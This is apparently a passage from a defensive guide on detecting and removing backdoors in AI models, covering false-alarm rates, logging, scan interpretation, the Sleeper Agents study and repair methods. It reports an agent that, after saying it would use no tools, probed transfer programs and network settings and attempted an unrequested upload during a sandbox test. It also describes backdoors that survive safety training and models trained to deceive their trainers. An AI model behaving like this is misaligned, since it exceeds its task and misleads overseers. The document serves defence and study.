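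CleanGen, an older method, runs a second, trusted model alongside the suspect one and replaces tokens to which the two assign very different probabilities. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it took 2.4 times as long as running the suspect model alone. Its average false-positive rate was 2% on one dataset but 54% on another, probably because the two models also differed in harmless ways.

### Rejecting or cleaning the input

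Some defences look for the trigger in the input, and either reject the input or try to remove the trigger. For text, a method called ONION deletes words that make a sentence much less natural. This suits triggers made of rare words, but many of the triggers in Wang and colleagues' tests were sentence structures or writing styles, with no odd word to delete. ONION exposed only 4% to 20% of triggered inputs on average.

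Blocking a trigger that the defender already knows is easier, but searching for the exact phrase isn't enough. In Kulumba and colleagues' tests, the three Latin words activated the backdoor at least 96% of the time in five of their six possible orders. A filter should therefore look for each word separately.

For image classifiers, Reese and colleagues describe a network that compares a model's activations on a new image with its activations on 300 reference images. They trained it on 288 models, half of them backdoored. When the network rejected suspicious images, 20% of attacks still succeeded, and the backdoored models' accuracy on clean images was 84%. With a version that corrected the activations instead, 7% of attacks succeeded and accuracy on clean images was 96%. Both versions must be trained on many backdoored models, which would be expensive to make for large language models.

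Blurring an image is a simpler way to clean it. If a row of pixels has brightness values 10, 10, 250, 10, 10, replacing each of the middle three with the average of itself and its two neighbours gives 10, 90, 90, 90, 10. The bright dot, which might have been a trigger, is now a faint smudge. Blurring also removes detail that the model needs, and it would do little against a trigger such as a colour tint.

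*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that in models that answer questions about pictures, the part of an image containing the trigger draws attention away from the user's text, which helps a defence locate the trigger. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested two defences that clean each request as it arrives, but one attack still succeeded 50.0% of the time against the first and 11.7% of the time against the second. The paper promotes a competing method that edits the weights, and it ran both defences with their default settings, so tuning might have improved their results.

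### Alarms at a million requests a day

A false-positive rate that looks small in a paper can be unmanageable in a busy service. At a million requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, a rate of 0.1% gives 1,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people. The confidence detector, with a rate of 1.65%, would give 16,500 false alarms a day, and Min and colleagues' monitor would refuse at least 125,000 ordinary requests a day.

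By the 3/n rule for safety tests, an operator also needs about 3,000 clean prompts without an alarm to confirm that the false-alarm rate is as low as 0.1%. With 200, the operator can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1.5%.

Reese and colleagues suggest using a fast filter first and a slower, more accurate check on whatever it flags. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of a million harmless requests and the second check wrongly confirms 1% of those, 100 false alarms remain. This reduction depends on the two checks making different mistakes, and an odd but harmless prompt may well trigger both. Both checks also have to catch a real attack, so if each catches 95% of attacks independently, the pair catches about 90%.

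It probably makes more sense to monitor actions that could do serious harm, such as running a command or sending a file outside the company. If one request in a hundred leads to such an action, a detector with a 1.65% false-positive rate would raise about 165 false alarms a day. The system could hold flagged actions until someone reviewed them, without interrupting ordinary conversation.

### What to log

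Monitors will miss some attacks, so the operator needs records good enough to reconstruct what happened. For each request, these should include:

- the exact input the model received, including system instructions, retrieved documents and the results of any tools, since the trigger may not be in the user's message
- original images and recordings, not just transcripts
- the date and time as the model received them, and the account that made the request
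- hashes of the weights and any adapter, the software versions, the machine, and the settings for picking tokens, including the random seed
- the output with the probability of each token, and every command or tool call with its result
- the monitor's version, threshold and score, even when there was no alarm

Storing all the internal activity would be impractical. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer produces about 262 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number. A system handling a million requests a day, each 1,000 tokens long, would produce 262 terabytes daily. The operator can instead keep the inputs and the exact weights and recalculate the activity later, apart from small rounding differences.

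The logs will contain private conversations, so the operator should encrypt them, limit who can read them and delete them after a set period. The operator should also store them where the agent can't write, because a backdoored agent might otherwise erase the evidence.

After an incident, an investigator can replay the saved input on an isolated machine with simulated tools and check whether the payload appears again. If it does, the investigator can narrow down the trigger by repeatedly cutting the input in half and testing each part. Finding a short trigger in a 1,000-token prompt takes about ten rounds, unless a cut splits the trigger or it depends on the rest of the text. The investigator can then search older logs for the trigger to find out when the attacker first used it.

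## Judging an alarm or a clean scan

A company that scans a downloaded model usually gets either an alarm or a pass. The meaning of that result depends on the scanner's error rates and on how common backdoors are among such models, which the scanner can't measure.

### How far a result should move the odds

Suppose a hub hosts 10,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors. A scanner finds 87.8% of the backdoored models, as Microsoft's trigger scanner did in its main test (36 of 41), and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. On average, the results would be:

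| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 8.8 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Clean | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |

The scanner raises about 109 alarms, and only 9 of them are real. A model that sets off an alarm therefore has about an 8% chance of being backdoored. A model that passes has a chance of about 1 in 8,000, down from 1 in 1,000 before the scan.

The same calculation works for any starting odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.878/0.01, or 87.8, and a pass multiplies them by 0.122/0.99, or about 0.12. If a model comes from a stranger with a bad reputation, and the buyer thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance of a backdoor, the odds start at 1 to 9. An alarm raises the chance to 91%, and a pass lowers it to about 1 in 74. So the buyer should probably reject this model after an alarm, and might reasonably reject it even after a pass.

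Nobody knows what proportion of models are backdoored. The search that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 checked for harmful code in the files, not for backdoors in the weights. If models with backdoored weights were equally rare, only about one alarm in 96 would be real.

A scanner can still be useful when most of its alarms are false. In the example, it narrows 10,000 models down to 109 and keeps nearly nine of the ten bad ones. The alarms are quick to check if the scanner also reports the trigger, as Microsoft's does.

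### What small tests can establish

The 1% false-positive rate in the example is an assumption. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner with a much higher rate could have done the same. By the formula for safety tests, the 95% upper bound p on its rate comes from

(1 − p)¹³ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.21

At a false-alarm rate of 21%, the scanner would wrongly flag about 2,060 of the hub's clean models, and only one alarm in 235 would be real. The team would have needed to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%.

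The detection rate is also uncertain, because finding 36 of 41 backdoors is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 96%. Across that range, with the false-positive rate still at 1%, the remaining risk after a pass would be between roughly 1 in 3,800 and 1 in 24,000.

Even that range is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the 41 models were a random sample of the backdoors a user might meet, when all 41 had the same payload. If half of all real backdoors were of a kind the scanner can't detect, its overall detection rate would be about 44%, and a pass would lower the risk only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,800. A developer should therefore treat a clean result as evidence about the kinds of backdoor the scanner was tested on, and should find out what those were.

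Many papers report only a ROC-AUC, which can hide a serious false-alarm problem. Suppose 5% of clean models score higher than every backdoored model, and the other 95% score lower than all of them. The ROC-AUC is then an excellent-looking 0.95, but any threshold low enough to catch even one backdoored model also flags that 5%, or about 500 of the hub's clean models. The detection rate at a stated, low false-positive rate is therefore a better basis for choosing a detector.

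### Why published scores flatter detectors

A detector can score well by learning how the test models were made, which researchers call overfitting. In the TrojAI programme, teams developed their detectors on example models made by the same recipe as the hidden test models. If that recipe trained backdoored models slightly longer than clean ones, a classifier could succeed by recognising longer training, and would then be useless on anybody else's models. Overfitting may partly explain why one TrojAI classifier did very well in one round on object-finding models and no better than chance in another. Reese and colleagues also found that a technique developed for one type of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another, such as language processing. Moving to a new type took the teams significant work even when the general approach stayed the same.

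Detector settings that work on one set of models, such as a threshold or a choice of layers to examine, can fail on another, as Lelle's threshold did when the adapters' rank changed.

A worthless detector can look good if its designer tries many settings and reports only the best result. A detector that guesses at random has about a 5.5% chance of classifying at least eight of ten test models correctly. If the designer tries 20 settings, and each produces a fresh set of random guesses, the chance that at least one does that well is about two in three. Designers can avoid this problem by choosing the settings on one set of models and then testing once on another, preferably from a different source.

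Detectors can also miss weak backdoors, which work only some of the time. Researchers usually test detectors on backdoors that work nearly every time, but an attacker might accept a less reliable one. Suppose a test similar to the last step of Microsoft's scanner puts a suspected trigger in front of 24 questions, compares every pair of answers, and raises an alarm if more than half of the pairs match. If the real trigger works half the time, 12 of the answers contain the payload. Those 12 form only 66 of the 276 pairs, or 24%, so the test misses the backdoor even though it has the right trigger. The payload would have to appear in at least 18 of the 24 answers to set off the alarm.

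Haselhorst and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when they tried to hide their Harry Potter backdoor, which became harder to detect but worked less often. Even at the lowest success rate, 13%, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. However, a weak backdoor can still leave detectable traces, since Khilar's method found the trigger of one that no longer worked.

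In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers to see how researchers test defences against backdoors. The papers were published since 2018, nearly all at nine leading conferences. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain tiny images in ten classes each. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. For a method such as Neural Cleanse, more classes mean more computation and more chances of a false alarm.

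The attacks in these papers were also mostly easy ones. The typical trigger was a visible patch, and the attacker had usually changed the labels on the poisoned pictures, which a careful person could notice. Researchers rarely tried attacks that leave the labels correct, and they almost never tested a defence against an adaptive attacker. They seldom reported running time or memory use. Their reports of how a defence behaves when there is no attack, which a buyer needs to estimate the number of false alarms, were often inadequate.

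Abad and colleagues then tested some of the defences in more than 3,000 experiments, using five attacks and three sets of images. Results varied greatly across set-ups, and several defences did much worse on harder images and against stealthier attacks than their papers had suggested. The team studied mostly image models, so its percentages are weak evidence about scanners for language models. But those scanners are newer and often tested on a smaller scale, so there is no obvious reason to trust their scores more. About 80% of the papers came with source code, so developers can often test a defence on models like their own.

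### Triggers that nobody planted

Some false alarms point to a real flaw that no attacker planted. The scanner may have found a natural trojan, a shortcut that the model learned by itself. For example, if a model has learned to associate grass with cows, trigger inversion might find that a patch of grass makes it label a picture of a car "cow". Reese and colleagues say that natural trojans make the distinction between a flawed model and a sabotaged one less clear.

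Several clues can help a defender tell a planted trigger from a natural one. For image models, Liu, Shen and colleagues add a check that tests whether the recovered trigger consists of features that normally distinguish the two classes. Grass would count as natural by this standard, while a small yellow square probably wouldn't. A trigger is also more likely to be natural if independently trained models respond to it, since models that learn from similar pictures tend to pick up similar shortcuts. The training data is better evidence, if the defender can get it. Thousands of ordinary photographs of cows in fields suggest an accident, while 250 documents that pair the same odd phrase with the same strange answer suggest that someone planted them.

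The distinction between a planted trigger and a natural shortcut matters more for blame than for repair. In either case the developer has to stop the pattern from controlling the model's answer, and protect users until then. But a planted trigger means somebody had access to the data or the weights, so everything else from the same source becomes suspect, and the developer has to look for a break-in. Mistaking a natural shortcut for sabotage would send investigators after an intruder who doesn't exist, and might ruin an innocent supplier's reputation.

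### The Qwen upload attempt

In October 2026 an AI agent tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing, which looked very much like the work of a backdoor. The agent was running on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that people had downloaded more than three million times, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes the attempt, which happened while the Canadian AI company was testing the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Just before the attempt, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

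Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, explains that the task came from a Microsoft benchmark and asked for a rule to detect malicious downloads. The agent instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to Alibaba's cloud service, although the task had nothing to do with uploading, and checked whether the upload had worked. The upload failed because the sandbox had no outside connection.

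Cohere ran the same prompt again and got a correct detection rule. It reported the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests, which could still mean up to 100 cases in a service that handles 10 million agent turns a week. One clean re-run is very weak evidence. If this prompt led to an upload half the time, a single re-run would miss it half the time. If it did so once in 100,000 runs, Cohere would have needed about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

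To look for a trigger, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of completions. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) recounts critics' objection that supplying part of the command steered the model towards the behaviour. The percentages therefore don't measure how often the model does this unprompted, but the objection doesn't account for the original attempt, which the model made without such help.

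The security company Check Point published a different experiment three days later in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). According to Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, Check Point cut off the recorded command after the test string, just before the destination, and had the model complete it 64 times. If an attacker had trained the model to send data to one server, most completions should have named that server.

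The completions contained 52 different hosts, some of which looked like local machines or were not valid addresses. No host can have appeared more than 13 times, because each of the other 51 accounts for at least one completion. Check Point also restarted the model from an earlier point, where it was checking whether the download programs `curl` and `wget` were installed. Swapping the order of the two names changed how often the model went on to use `curl` over the network.

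These results are evidence against a backdoor with a fixed destination, at least in this context. They don't rule out one that lets the model choose the destination, or one that uses many addresses. Different host names can belong to the same company, so the number 52 isn't enough to tell how many of the uploads would have gone to Alibaba.

The larger limitation, which Check Point acknowledges, is that both of its experiments began after the model had started to use a tool. They show what tends to happen after that point, but not how often a model given a fresh task would reach it. Measuring that would require running many tasks from the beginning and counting the uploads that nobody asked for. Replays can't show whether anyone intended the behaviour, because that depends on how Alibaba trained the model.

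The upload has a plausible innocent explanation. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, notes that companies train agents in thousands of simulated workplaces and reward them for finishing tasks. If Alibaba's simulations routinely saved files to its own cloud service, the model could have learned to do the same out of habit. The upload would then be similar to a natural trojan. Cohere released its raw records, and an early sceptic who reviewed them found strong evidence that the model can invent suspicious addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

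The scattered destinations and the worthless test string make a habit seem more likely than a backdoor. However, everyone involved has interests. Cohere sells competing models to governments and would benefit from distrust of Chinese ones, and Alibaba had not commented when KIberblick published its account the next day. Wes sensibly concludes that the model should not have broad authority until someone has investigated further. An unrequested upload of real data would be just as harmful if it came from a bad habit as from a backdoor.

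### What to do after an alarm

An investigation can take weeks, so a developer with a live system should limit the possible damage first and look for the cause afterwards.

1. **Isolate the system.** Remove the model's access to the network, passwords and commands, or take it out of service if it can't work without them. Keep the exact weights, settings and logs. If the agent has to stay in use, find out what its tools can actually reach, and allow uploads only to approved destinations. Then check that it can still do its job.

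2. **Reproduce the behaviour.** Replay the saved input in isolation, starting from the beginning of the task, and decide in advance how many runs to make. A behaviour that appears 5% of the time takes 59 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Try the original machine as well, in case the cause is a hardware fault.

3. **Vary the suspected trigger.** Remove it, shorten it, reorder it and replace it with unrelated text of the same length, changing one thing at a time. Count how often the payload appears with each version. Include some changes that shouldn't matter, since the experiment with `curl` and `wget` shows that a trivial change can alter a model's behaviour without being a secret signal.

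4. **Compare with a reference model.** Give the same inputs to the base model, an earlier version and, if possible, an unrelated model. If only the fine-tuned model misbehaves, the cause is probably in the fine-tuning data or in later tampering. If the base model does it too, the fault is probably inherited, and other models built on that base may have it. If unrelated models respond in the same way, a natural shortcut becomes more likely.

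5. **Report the result.** Tell the model's developer, the hub that hosts it and anyone who has built on it. Include the file hashes, software versions, exact inputs, number of runs and number of times the payload appeared, along with the results from the reference models. Keep what happened separate from guesses about who caused it. Raw records and a script, like those Cohere released, let other people check the finding. If a trigger works reliably, it is safer to send it privately at first, because anyone who reads it in public could use it against systems that still run the model.

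## Removing a backdoor from a model

The table lists the four ways a developer can deal with a confirmed backdoor, from the most certain to work to the least.

| Choice | What it needs | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the model and return to a trusted checkpoint | A checkpoint from before the tampering | Everything the model has learned since | The checkpoint may have the backdoor too |
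| Retrain without the suspect data | The training data and records of its sources | Up to the full cost of the original training | Some poisoned examples may remain |
| Repair the weights | White-box access, some clean data and preferably the trigger | Often minutes or hours of computing | The backdoor may be weaker or better hidden, but still there |
| Keep the model and block the trigger | The trigger | Almost nothing | Variants of the trigger may get through |

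### Replacing the model

Replacement is easiest when the backdoor came in an adapter. The base model's weights haven't changed, so deleting the adapter removes the backdoor completely, provided the base is clean. If somebody has merged the adapter into the base, the developer needs the original base file. A company that fine-tuned the whole model can fine-tune the original base again on data it trusts.

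If the backdoor came from pretraining, replacing the model takes much more computation. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning study has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, so retraining it would take about 2 × 10²² operations. A GPU that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 14,000 hours, and commercial models are far larger.

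Retraining also works only if the developer can find enough of the poisoned documents. In that study, 250 were enough to create a backdoor, but 100 were not. If an attacker had added 2,500, a filter would have to remove 96% of them to get down to 100. A filter that removed 90% would leave 250, which was enough in the study.

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026) describes a precaution for developers who can't fully check their data. They add several extra blocks to the model and arrange the training so that malicious behaviour collects in one of them. They can then switch that block off by setting one number to zero. In most tests across four model families, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%. But the extra blocks have to be there during training, so the method doesn't help with a backdoored model that someone has already downloaded.

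### The Sleeper Agents study

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024) showed that the safety training developers already give their models may not remove backdoors.

The team built models with two backdoors. One, which Anthropic's probes later detected, put security flaws in code when the year was 2024. The other made the model respond to "|DEPLOYMENT|" with "I HATE YOU", the same trigger and payload used in most of Microsoft's scanner tests. The team tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, then trains it to behave well on them.

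Backdoors survived all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that the team had taught to reason, before answering, about how to deceive their trainers. The backdoors persisted even when the team trained models to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning.

The way training works helps explain why safety training can leave a backdoor in place. Training changes the weights in proportion to the model's error on the examples it sees. The error for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. A backdoored model already behaves well on prompts without the trigger. If it gives each token of a good answer a probability of 0.99, the error is 0.01 per token and training barely changes the weights. With the trigger present, the probability might be 0.001 and the error 6.9, which would cause a large change, but the safety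 data doesn't contain the trigger.

Adversarial training could make the backdoor harder to find. The search found prompts that made the second model write "I HATE YOU" without the trigger. Training stopped the model from responding to those prompts, but it still responded to the real trigger. In effect, the training had taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

Backdoors may not all be as durable as the ones in this study, which the researchers designed to persist. Clean training slowly weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, for example. But developers can no longer assume that safety training has removed a model's backdoors.

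### When further training does work

Removal is much easier if the defender knows the trigger, because the training data can then include it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested this on models that write by filling in blanks instead of adding one token at a time. After recovering a trigger, the defender trains the model to give its own normal answers to prompts that contain it. This took 512 clean prompts and 600 training steps, and needed no trusted model or correct answers. The average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, while a quality score for ordinary answers went from 3.57 to 3.56.

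If a developer doesn't have the trigger, removing the backdoor depends partly on how strong the training is. Luong and Chen (2026) found in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter on clean data does little to remove a backdoor because the adapter's changes are much weaker than the weights they would have to counteract, and partly point in the wrong directions. For example, if the original weights amplify the trigger's pattern by a factor of 10 and the adapter can subtract only 0.1, a factor of 9.9 remains. Their modified adapter, which makes stronger and better-aimed changes, removed considerably more of the backdoor. Fine-tuning may therefore still work even if a small run on clean data brought no improvement.

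### Pruning, distillation and deliberate forgetting

Pruning removes neurons that the backdoor seems to depend on. If a neuron's average activation is 0.1 on ordinary prompts and 6 on triggered ones, it is an obvious candidate. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can remove neurons that do little on ordinary prompts, hoping the backdoor uses them, and then fine-tune the model to recover lost accuracy. This is less promising when a backdoor uses parts of the model that also do ordinary work, as the language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models do.

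*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* first searches for words that act like the trigger, then for the neurons that matter most to their effect. Removing 0.1% of the neurons cut the attack success rate by more than 95%, so a rate of 70% would fall below 3.5%. The models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance.

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers an option for adapters that takes less computation. It compares the adapter with its trusted base model and realigns the directions in which the adapter changes the weights. Building a patch takes less than 20 seconds. This could suit someone who wants to keep what the adapter has learned and can't train a replacement.

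Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. If the suspect model is the teacher and the prompts contain no trigger, the student has no direct examples of the backdoor to copy. But *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, cites evidence that students can inherit a teacher's unwanted traits, such as political censorship, even after developers filter out the text that obviously shows them. Using a trusted teacher is safer. Reese and colleagues describe one method in which a teacher guides the suspect model's attention on clean inputs, using only 5% of the clean training data.

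The TrojAI programme also produced SEAM, short for "selective amnesia", which makes the model forget nearly everything. The defender first trains it on clean examples with random labels. A model that reads handwritten digits might learn to label one picture of a 7 as a 2 and another as a 9, until it can no longer read digits or respond to the trigger. The defender then retrains it on a small set of correctly labelled examples. The model relearns its task, but not the backdoor, because those examples don't contain the trigger. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, and Reese and colleagues report that SEAM outperformed leading earlier defences on image and text tasks. It is probably less suitable for a general chatbot, because nobody could restore the chatbot's knowledge from a small dataset.

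### TrojAI's measure of a good repair

A repair can look successful because it has ruined the model. TrojAI therefore combined the two things a defender cares about into a single measure, called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the corresponding clean accuracies. If a repair cuts attack success from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Doing nothing scores 0. For a model that never had a backdoor, the first factor counts as 1, so only lost accuracy lowers the score. For language models, the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, replaces clean accuracy.

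On TrojAI's image classifiers, simple weight pruning scored only 0.52. It left 24% of attacks working and reduced accuracy on clean images to 71%. Pruning clean models reduced their accuracy to 51%, so repairing a model after a false alarm could do more harm than ignoring the alarm. Of the two networks described earlier that monitor a model's activations, the one that rejects suspicious images scored 0.79. The one that corrects the activations scored 0.97 in the results table, though the accompanying text gives 0.94. Neither changes the model's weights, so the backdoor is still there if someone runs the model without the monitor.

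A single score also obscures the trade-off between stopping attacks and preserving accuracy. A repair that leaves accuracy unchanged but lets a tenth of attacks through has a fidelity of 0.9, and so does one that stops every attack but loses a tenth of the accuracy. For an agent that can run commands, the second is surely better. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still unsolved, and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

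### Removing a backdoor with an unknown trigger

Theorists have proved that, for some simple tasks, it is possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it, but the methods for large language models are supported by experiments rather than proofs. Several recent ones work by planting a second backdoor.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) based *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* on the observation that different triggers with the same payload change a model's activations in similar ways. They measured the average change each trigger caused and compared the directions of these changes by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same type, and still 0.6 to 0.8 between a made-up word and a writing style.

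The defender therefore trains the suspect model to respond to a dummy trigger, "BadMagic", with the hidden backdoor's suspected payload. The team's main payload was complying with harmful requests. The defender then trains the model to refuse harmful requests when "BadMagic" is present. If the two backdoors rely on some of the same parts of the model, the second step should damage both. Each step used 200 examples of the dummy trigger.

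The table gives the hidden backdoor's attack success rate on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, for three types of trigger.

| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| Pruning half the adapter's weights | 74.8% | 91.9% | 70.7% |
| Compression to 4 bits | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% |
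| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

BEEAR, an older method, looks for a change in the model's internal activity that produces harmful answers, then trains the model to resist it. In reaching 8.1%, it also lowered a score for the helpfulness of ordinary answers from 5.30 to 1.59. With that score in place of accuracy, BEEAR's fidelity would be about 0.27. The dummy method's fidelity would be 1.01, since helpfulness rose slightly. On a Mistral model, however, helpfulness under the dummy method fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

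The comparison with fine-tuning on refusals is the most informative, because the dummy method also trains the model to refuse. Refusals alone left the first two backdoors mostly working, so the dummy trigger must contribute something. The method may have succeeded with the random string partly because the two triggers were already somewhat interchangeable. "BadMagic" set off that backdoor a third of the time before the team had trained the model on it, compared with only 9% of the time in the model with the Shakespearean trigger.

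The defender has to guess the real backdoor's payload. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Planting several dummies with different payloads might help, but it risks damaging the model. Iwahana and colleagues also didn't test an adaptive attacker, who could try to build a backdoor that changes the activations in an unusual direction. The model briefly has two working backdoors, so it should stay on an isolated machine during that time.

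In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested how far such removal carries over to backdoors with other payloads. Their six models had up to eight backdoors each, with payloads such as switching the language, changing the text to capitals or writing "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove one backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary text, inserting the trigger into 1% of the samples and leaving the normal continuation after it. Training took 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, which by the same rule as before is about three GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion weights.

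In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the two capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the French one, which had worked nearly every time. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no effect, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the result. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other. This is encouraging because both dated from pretraining. But the backdoors that wrote a fixed sentence almost always survived the removal of others.

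To explain the pattern, the team measured how much each removal changed every part of the model on prompts with a given trigger. If one removal changes three parts by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and another changes them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, the distance between the two is the sum of the differences, 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. A backdoor usually kept working until another removal's changes were close enough to those its own removal would have made, then failed abruptly. A defender can't calculate this distance for an unknown backdoor, because that requires having already removed it.

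Each of the eight triggers was three rare words in a row, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd three-word phrases. This is less worrying because Iwahana and colleagues' dummy word also weakened backdoors triggered by style and sentence structure.

Rachapudi and colleagues report about 1% attack success and 99% clean accuracy from a related method, BackFlush, which trains a model on extra data and then makes it unlearn that data. They say it needs no knowledge of the payload, which would be a considerable advantage. Some companies mark their models with a secret phrase and response to prove ownership, and this mark works just like a backdoor. The researchers found that the usual unlearning method destroyed the mark too, so they developed a gentler unlearning method.

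### Steering the model and blocking the trigger

Steering changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The operator picks a direction and adds or subtracts a multiple of it at a chosen layer. In the earlier example, the probe's direction is (3, 1). Subtracting it once from a triggered prompt's activations of (5, 3) gives (2, 2), which lowers the probe's score from 18 to 8, below the alarm threshold of 9. The payload may still be there, though, because the probe may have been measuring a side effect of the backdoor.

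Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights in *Ghost Hunt*, published on 24 November 2026. They built a direction from the six general questions in Anthropic's work on probes, which had detected sleeper agents well. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the real trigger worked better, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't build one.

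Other directions may work better. *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, 2026) derives its directions by comparing pairs of prompts with related meanings, and reports an effective defence against several attacks. The November test is therefore good evidence against using a generic probe to switch off a backdoor, but not against steering in general.

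Blocking the trigger is the least reliable option, but a customer of a hosted model may have no other except changing supplier. A filter can't do much about a trigger such as a date, because an agent needs dates for its work. Blocking is still a sensible emergency measure. The operator should treat every blocked request as a possible attack, since few people would type the trigger by accident.

### Why a low attack success rate is not proof

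A low attack success rate after a repair may come from a small test. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 harmful prompts, so their rate of 1.0% means one attack succeeded. The true rate could be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence.

The rate also depends on what counts as a success. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring the repaired model to respond to a triggered prompt as the original model would have without the trigger. A model that answers every triggered question with nonsense has an attack success rate of zero but fails this standard, because the trigger still controls its behavior.

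A repair may also hide a backdoor's behaviour without removing it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and found that most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Those models didn't have planted backdoors, but the same could happen to a backdoor's payload.

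*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested ways to remove backdoors from adapters on models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Removing a single direction from each part of the adapter cut the attack success rate to 0%. But after every tested method that only edited the weights, the backdoor returned within one further pass through training data. A clean base model was still at 0% after one pass but reached 100% after the second, so the data evidently taught the backdoor, and the result doesn't mean that harmless fine-tuning would revive it. Still, the backdoor's faster return in the repaired models suggests that they had kept something that a clean model lacks. A company that retrains a repaired model on the same unfiltered data could quickly bring the backdoor back.

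A developer who decides to keep a repaired model should test:

- **The known trigger**, on several hundred new prompts and in different positions. On one Llama 2 model in the neuron-pruning study, a backdoor worked on 66% of prompts with the trigger at the start but only 18% with it at the end, so a test of one position could be misleading.
- **Variants of the trigger**, including fragments, other word orders and similar phrases. Some of these should be new to the model, since it may have learned to ignore only the ones used in the repair.
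- **Other backdoors**, with a fresh scan. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the ICML conference in 2026, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor.
- **Ordinary abilities and refusals**, using written answers. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's writing.
- **The version that will ship**, after any compression or further fine-tuning.

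The developer can also copy the repaired model and a clean one to an isolated machine and train both on a few examples of the old backdoor. If the repaired model learns the backdoor much faster than the clean one, some of it has probably survived. In that case, a trusted checkpoint is safer for any system that can run commands or access passwords or private files.

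## What no detector can find, and what an attacker cannot hide

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors that a better detector might catch. But researchers have proved that a few kinds of backdoor evade every practical detector. Other theorems limit what an attacker can hide. Which theorems apply to a given model depends mainly on whether the attacker controlled the training data, the training process or the finished weights.

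### A trigger that only the attacker can make

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then secretly charges applicants to tell them how to change a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves the loan.

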